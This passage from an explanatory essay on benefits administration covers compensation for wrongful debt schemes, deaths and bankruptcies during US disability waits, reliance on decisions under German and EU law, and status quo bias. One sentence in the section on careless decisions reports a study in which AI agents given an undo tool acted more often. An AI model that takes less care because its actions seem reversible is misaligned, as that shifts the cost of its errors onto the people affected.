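The combined scheme is the best of the three, but it relies on the worst-affected people to ask. If half of the 300 don't, 3 million in losses go uncovered. The agency should therefore contact anyone whose file mentions arrears or an eviction.

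Australia's second settlement is similar, except that people can choose between a flat payment and an individual assessment. Someone who repaid an unlawful debt can take A$1,750 without proving anything. Someone who never paid, or who turned out to owe at least as much as she had paid, can take A$1,000 if she shows some loss. Anyone who lost more can ask for an assessment, which may award up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness and further sums for financial loss. The flat payments are due at least a year before the assessed ones, but a person who received her debt in 2016 may still have waited more than ten years for A$1,750.

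The Dutch minimum payment of €30,000 did not make that scheme quick either. About 60% of recognised parents received exactly this amount, so the state did not need to calculate a precise figure for most of them. But it still had to decide who was a victim, and because so much money was at stake, it assessed nearly every applicant in detail. This took until the end of 2025. A flat payment saves the most time when the agency can tell from its own records who qualifies, as Australia's government largely could. A smaller first payment would also have made mistakes about eligibility less expensive for the Dutch state.

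People may prefer a slower process for reasons other than money. MijnHerstel can make an offer within about a month, while SGH takes three times as long and has a waiting list in some regions. Both follow the same principles for calculating damages, yet four out of five parents choose SGH. Some may expect it to award more. Others probably want someone to listen to what happened to them, which they can't get from an online form.

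Since the summer of 2026, Dutch parents whose losses exceed the standard amounts have also been able to ask for an individual calculation. They have to show that the benefit decision probably caused each loss and how large the loss was. One Australian claimant objected to a similar requirement because people in severe hardship often couldn't afford a doctor at the time and were in no position to keep evidence. An agency can make losses easier to prove by supplying its own records of what it took and when, and by accepting that it caused rent arrears that began the month after it wrongly stopped a benefit, unless there is evidence of another cause.

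## Recognising when a reversible course is the wrong one

Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands would all have spared people great harm by checking before they demanded money. But agencies have also harmed people by acting slowly, and one that prefers reversible decisions without considering their drawbacks can do serious damage while appearing cautious.

### People who die or go bankrupt while waiting

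Americans who are too ill to work can claim disability benefits from the Social Security Administration and appeal if it refuses. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Social Security Disability* (2020), 109,725 of the people who appealed between fiscal years 2008 and 2019 died before they had a final decision. Between 2014 and 2019, about 48,000 filed for bankruptcy while they waited. For people who claimed in 2015 and then appealed, the median wait from the first claim to the end of the appeal was 839 days.

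GAO had no information on causes of death, and people who claim disability benefits are often seriously ill, so these figures don't show that the wait caused any deaths. GAO also didn't try to establish why people went bankrupt. Another 45,000 applicants had filed for bankruptcy before they claimed, and 90,000 did so after their final decision, so illness and lost earnings probably explain many of the cases. But the agency eventually approved about 21,400 (44.6%) of the people who went bankrupt while waiting, and the arrears it could pay them didn't undo their bankruptcies.

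About 30,000 people died in fiscal year 2023 while waiting for a disability decision, according to Nextgov/FCW's *30,000 died in fiscal 2023 waiting for disability decisions from Social Security* (2024). *Deaths While Waiting for a Disability Decision* (2025), from NOSSCR, an association of claimants' representatives, traces the estimate to the Social Security Administration's chief actuary. The estimate can't be compared with GAO's figure of 11,181 deaths in 2018, which covers only appeals, because it also includes people waiting for a first decision, and the most severely ill applicants tend to win at that stage. The agency says it has since cut pending claims from 1.27 million in June 2024 to 830,000, according to Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says* (2026).

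An agency can prevent much of this harm without rushing its decisions by making a provisional award, which pays the applicant now and leaves the final decision until later. Supplemental Security Income, an American benefit for people with very little money, has a version of this. According to the Social Security Administration's *Presumptive Disability and Blindness* (1980), an applicant who appears to be disabled can receive payments for up to six months before the formal finding. If the agency later finds that she isn't disabled, she keeps the money. The agency's *Understanding Supplemental Security Income Expedited Payments* (2026) shows that the payments still exist.

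California's unemployment agency, the Employment Development Department (EDD), agreed in a 2021 legal settlement to pay people while it investigated their eligibility. By law it had two weeks to decide whether a claimant was eligible, but about 120,000 people had been waiting more than 21 days, according to KTVU's *California EDD can't freeze unemployment checks, must 'pay now' during eligibility investigations*. EDD's *Claim Status* page says that claimants who turn out to be ineligible may have to return these payments.

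A claimant who has to repay benefits she has already spent on rent may be worse off than if she had never received them. Comstock's *Researchers Worry Low-Income Californians May Have Trouble Repaying Unemployment Benefits* describes how California asked people who had already received benefits to prove that they had been working or planning to work before they claimed. Someone who had received full benefits but couldn't find the documents might owe over $32,000.

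On the benefits agency's figures, holding 1,000 flagged first claims during a month's check does 900,000 of lasting harm, while paying them gives 350,000 to the 700 ineligible applicants, or 500 each. The agency could then demand that money back. If the demand does more than 500 of lasting harm to the average person, the agency would do better to write the money off, even if it could recover every payment. If the harm is above about 1,286 per person, holding the claims would have been better than paying them and demanding the money back.

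Writing off every mistaken payment might attract people who know they don't qualify. Supplemental Security Income limits this risk by writing off payments only when the applicant is found not to meet the medical criteria. The Social Security Administration still reclaims payments if the applicant had too much income or savings, according to its staff instructions, *Field Office (FO) Responsibilities in Presumptive Disability (PD) and Presumptive Blindness (PB)* (2024). This division is sensible because an applicant usually knows how much money she has but can't know how an examiner will rate her back injury. The six-month limit on the payments is harder to defend. In April 2024, a first decision took almost eight months, so the payments could run out before the agency decided.

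An agency has probably overlooked the harm of waiting if it can't say what has happened to the people in its queue. A spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that the Social Security Administration had never before calculated how many people died while waiting at all three levels.

### Decisions that people can rely on

In 1997 Croatia's employment service granted a woman unemployment benefit without stating an end date. The law allowed her only 12 months, but the service kept paying her until 2001. It then demanded that she repay about €2,600 plus interest. She had a psychiatric illness and no income, and she had spent the money on living expenses.

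In *Čakarević v. Croatia* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights held that the demand violated Čakarević's right to property. She had a legitimate expectation, a reasonable belief protected by law, that she could rely on the decision. The court accepted that authorities must be free to correct their mistakes for the future. But when a mistake is entirely the authority's own, the authority should not normally correct it at the person's expense. Here the state had "avoided any consequences of its own error".

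British courts have also protected people who relied on what an authority told them. Williams, in *Overpayments*, describes a 2023 High Court case about a mother, K, who repeatedly asked the Department for Work and Pensions whether she should be receiving universal credit for her 17-year-old son, an apprentice. Officials wrongly assured her that she should, and the court held that it would be unfair to let the department recover the money. An agency that lets an AI agent answer such questions should keep a record of its replies, since a mistaken assurance from the agent might also prevent the agency from recovering an overpayment.

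People also need decisions to become final. A family can't sensibly sign a lease if the agency may withdraw its housing support at any time, and a business can't rely on a permit that an official may reconsider every year. In German law, even an unlawful decision normally becomes final once the time for challenging it has passed, unless its defects are serious enough to make it void. A teaching text (Mohr Siebeck, 2026) describes the authority's power to annul such a decision later as an exception to finality, with graded protection for people who benefited from the decision.

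The best answer to this objection is to make some errors easier to reverse than others, as German social law does. The table summarises the rules for an ongoing benefit, as the federal employment agency (Bundesagentur für Arbeit) explains them to its staff in *§ 44 SGB X Rücknahme eines rechtswidrigen nicht begünstigenden Verwaltungsakts* (2018) and *§ 45 SGB X Rücknahme eines rechtswidrigen begünstigenden Verwaltungsaktes* (2018).

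| | Wrongful refusal or cut | Wrongful award |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agency annul a final decision? | It must, once it recognises the error | Only if the public interest outweighs the claimant's reliance, or she was at fault |
| What happens to past payments? | The agency pays arrears for up to four years, counted from 1 January | A blameless claimant normally keeps them |
| How long does the agency have? | The limit is on arrears, not on annulment | Usually two years if she was blameless and ten if she was grossly negligent, with no limit for fraud |

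To reclaim past payments, even those obtained by fraud, the employment agency has to act within a year of learning the relevant facts. Its instructions give the example of M, who obtained a year of unemployment benefit by deception. The agency learned of this in June 2017, but nobody acted until a clerk opened the file the following May. By the time M's deadline for replying had passed, the year was over, and the agency could no longer annul the award.

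The German rules work less well for mistakes that software repeats. If the employment agency has interpreted a provision differently from the settled case law of the Federal Social Court, it corrects final decisions only from the date of that case law. People who challenged their decisions in time can also get arrears for the earlier period. An automated system could apply one misreading to 10,000 people, most of whom would never object and would therefore lose those arrears. An agency that adopts the German approach should leave out this exception, at least for errors in its own software.

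European Union law has a similar gap. A Dutch poultry exporter, Kühne & Heitz, had to repay export subsidies because officials had put its products in the wrong customs category. It lost in the final Dutch court in 1991, and three years later the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the rules as the company had. As European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-453/00* (2004) explains, EU law doesn't generally require authorities to reopen final decisions, because people need legal certainty. But an authority must review a final decision if:

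- national law lets it reopen the decision
- the decision became final because of a judgment by a court of last resort
- that judgment misinterpreted EU law, and the court hadn't asked the Court of Justice for a ruling
- the person complained immediately after learning of the later judgment

In *Willy Kempter KG v Hauptzollamt Hamburg-Jonas* (2008), the European Court of Justice relaxed these conditions slightly. The person need not have raised the point of EU law in the national courts, and EU law sets no deadline for requesting a review, although member states may set a reasonable one. The rule still helps only people who exhausted their appeals, so it would not help the benefits agency's 2,700 eligible claimants who never appealed.

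Asymmetry also works badly when a decision in one person's favour harms another. If an agency gives a council flat to the wrong family, giving it to the family at the top of the waiting list means moving out the family that now lives there. In *Kühne & Heitz*, the court told the authority to protect the interests of third parties when it reviewed its decision. For scarce goods like housing, an agency should check more carefully before it decides, and offer the next suitable flat to any family it wrongly passed over.

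A manager can tell that decisions have become too easy to reopen when claimants keep calling to ask whether an award is really theirs, as K did, or when staff reopen the same award several times without new facts.

### Careless decisions

If an agency can easily reverse a decision, its staff may take less care in making it. When the agency wrongly stops a payment, it saves money immediately, while the claimant has to gather evidence, make calls and live without the money until someone corrects the mistake.

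The evidence for this effect is mostly indirect. When HMRC suspended families' child benefit, it planned to reinstate those who were eligible and expected the suspension to cause them only a small administrative burden. Australia's government kept averaging people's incomes after tribunals had rejected the method in individual cases. In the closest thing to an experiment, Zhao and colleagues gave AI agents an undo tool, and agents that had held back acted more often. None of this proves that officials behave the same way, and HMRC might have suspended the payments even if reinstatement had been difficult.

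One remedy is to charge the agency for each payment it wrongly stops. Suppose the benefits agency considers only its own budget. Stopping a payment at once saves it 4,200 per flag on average, even if it later repays every eligible claimant, while checking first saves 3,800. A charge of more than about 1,333 per wrongful stop would remove this 400 advantage.

But if the charge applies only when a claimant wins an appeal, it has to be much higher. Appeals correct only 8% of the agency's wrongful stops, so the charge would have to exceed about 16,700 to offset the 400. Even that would be too low, because the agency also keeps the money it owes eligible people who don't appeal. A large charge would give the agency's reviewers a strong reason to reject good appeals.

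The agency should therefore pay according to the error rate in an independent random sample, whether or not anyone appealed. If auditors find that 30% of the sampled stops were wrong, the agency pays for 30% of all its stops. The money should go to finding and compensating the people affected, since a fine that only moves money between government departments may change little. Charging the agency won't help if it lacks the staff to do better, as the Dutch government found when penalties for late decisions stopped working as an incentive.

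Charges can also discourage generosity. If a local office had to cover every mistaken provisional award from its own budget, it might stop making provisional awards. A central fund should pay for the mistaken ones.

An auditor can look through the files for signs of carelessness. If staff justify doubtful decisions by noting that the claimant can always appeal, or if decisions get faster while the sampled error rate rises, the agency is probably relying on being able to reverse decisions instead of checking them first.

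### Small steps that add up

A series of staffing cuts, each easily reversed, can leave an agency unable to return to its old process. Suppose an agency has 200 experienced caseworkers and needs 150 of them to take back all the cases its AI system handles. Each year, 5% of its caseworkers leave and it doesn't replace them. It could easily replace the ten who leave in the first year. After five years it has about 155 caseworkers, and after six about 147. By then it can't withdraw the system without a long period of hiring and training.

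The Social Security Administration had a similar problem that didn't involve AI. O'Malley, then its commissioner, told Nextgov/FCW in 2024 that nine years of steady reductions had brought staffing to its lowest level in 27 years. Some of the state offices that make the first disability decisions were operating largely with trainees. Over a decade, the agency's administrative budget had also fallen from about 1.2% to 0.95% of the benefits it paid. Each year's cut was small enough for Congress to reverse in the next budget, but restoring the money wouldn't immediately replace staff who had judged disability claims for 20 years.

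The agency then lost many more people at once. Romig and O'Connor (2026), in *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*, calculate that it lost roughly 7,500 employees, or 13%, between January 2025 and January 2026, and they attribute this to deliberate policy. The agency reports that its backlog of disability claims still kept shrinking, so fewer staff don't always mean slower decisions. But a smaller backlog isn't evidence that the decisions are correct, or that the agency could cope if its new methods failed.

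An agency can guard against this by setting a minimum in advance and treating any step that would cross it as irreversible, however small. In the example, the sixth year's cut would need the same approval as a decision to keep the system for good. The minimum should cover skills as well as headcount, because 150 trainees couldn't take over the work of 150 experienced caseworkers. Two warning signs are that practice runs of the old process take longer each time and that only one or two people still know how to do a particular task.

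Small steps can also add up to serious harm for a single claimant. A system might request a document from her in January, suspend her payment for five days in March and request another document in May. An AI agent that grades each action separately would rate none of them as serious, but by summer she may have lost a job because of the time spent on paperwork. The case system should count everything the agency has done to each claimant over the past year and send the case to a caseworker before adding more.

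### Preferring things as they are

People often favour an existing arrangement simply because it exists. A rule that favours reversible actions can make this worse, because leaving things alone looks like the most reversible choice. The current caseload may already be full of mistakes, and such a rule could leave them in place, as could an AI agent whose baseline is doing nothing.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a check for status quo bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006). If someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity and also bad to reduce it, they should explain why the present level is better than a higher or lower one. If they can't, they may have this bias.

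Suppose the benefits agency takes 240 days to decide a claim. Its managers reject an AI system that would cut this to 180, because it would be hard to withdraw later. They presumably wouldn't want to lengthen the wait to 300 days either, so they need to explain why 240 is best. Bostrom and Ord accept that the cost or risk of a transition can justify keeping the current system, and the value of waiting for better information can too. But managers who wait for better information should be able to say what they expect to learn and roughly what it is worth.

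Bostrom and Ord also describe a double reversal test. Suppose a staff shortage is about to raise the wait to 300 days, and the managers would accept the AI system to keep it at 240. The shortage later ends, and the wait falls to 180 days. If the managers wouldn't then withdraw the system to bring back the 240-day wait, their original objection may have been to change itself. The test is less decisive here because by then the managers would have years of evidence about the system that they lacked when they first rejected it.

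A practitioner should suspect this bias when an agency demands evidence from a new system that it has never collected about the old one. Managers may ask for the AI system's error rate for every group of claimants but never have rechecked a random sample of their own caseworkers' refusals. GAO found that 49% of American disability applicants whose appeals had concluded eventually won. Some may have become more ill or found better evidence, but a process with that record shouldn't be treated as the safe default without a closer look.

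### When to commit at once

An official can work through these steps for a type of decision, or for a single difficult case.

1. Write down what will happen to the person, and to anyone else affected, if the agency does nothing for a month.
2. If the wait could cause a serious loss that nobody can repair, look for a provisional step that would prevent it, such as a payment the person won't have to return. Take that step today and keep checking.
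3. If no provisional step would work, compare the expected losses. Commit at once if waiting is likely to do more harm than a mistaken decision. An official who has to decide whether to evacuate a street before a flood can't wait for the water to confirm the forecast.
4. If the wait would do no serious harm, ask what the agency will learn, and when. Commit at once if nothing it could learn in time would change the decision, or if the information is worth less than the delay.
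5. If the decision is in the person's favour and the checks are complete, make it final at once, so that she can plan. Reopen the past only for fraud or serious fault on her part. If the decision is against her, keep it open to correction.
6. In all other cases, wait, but set a date and name the official who will decide on that day with whatever evidence there is.
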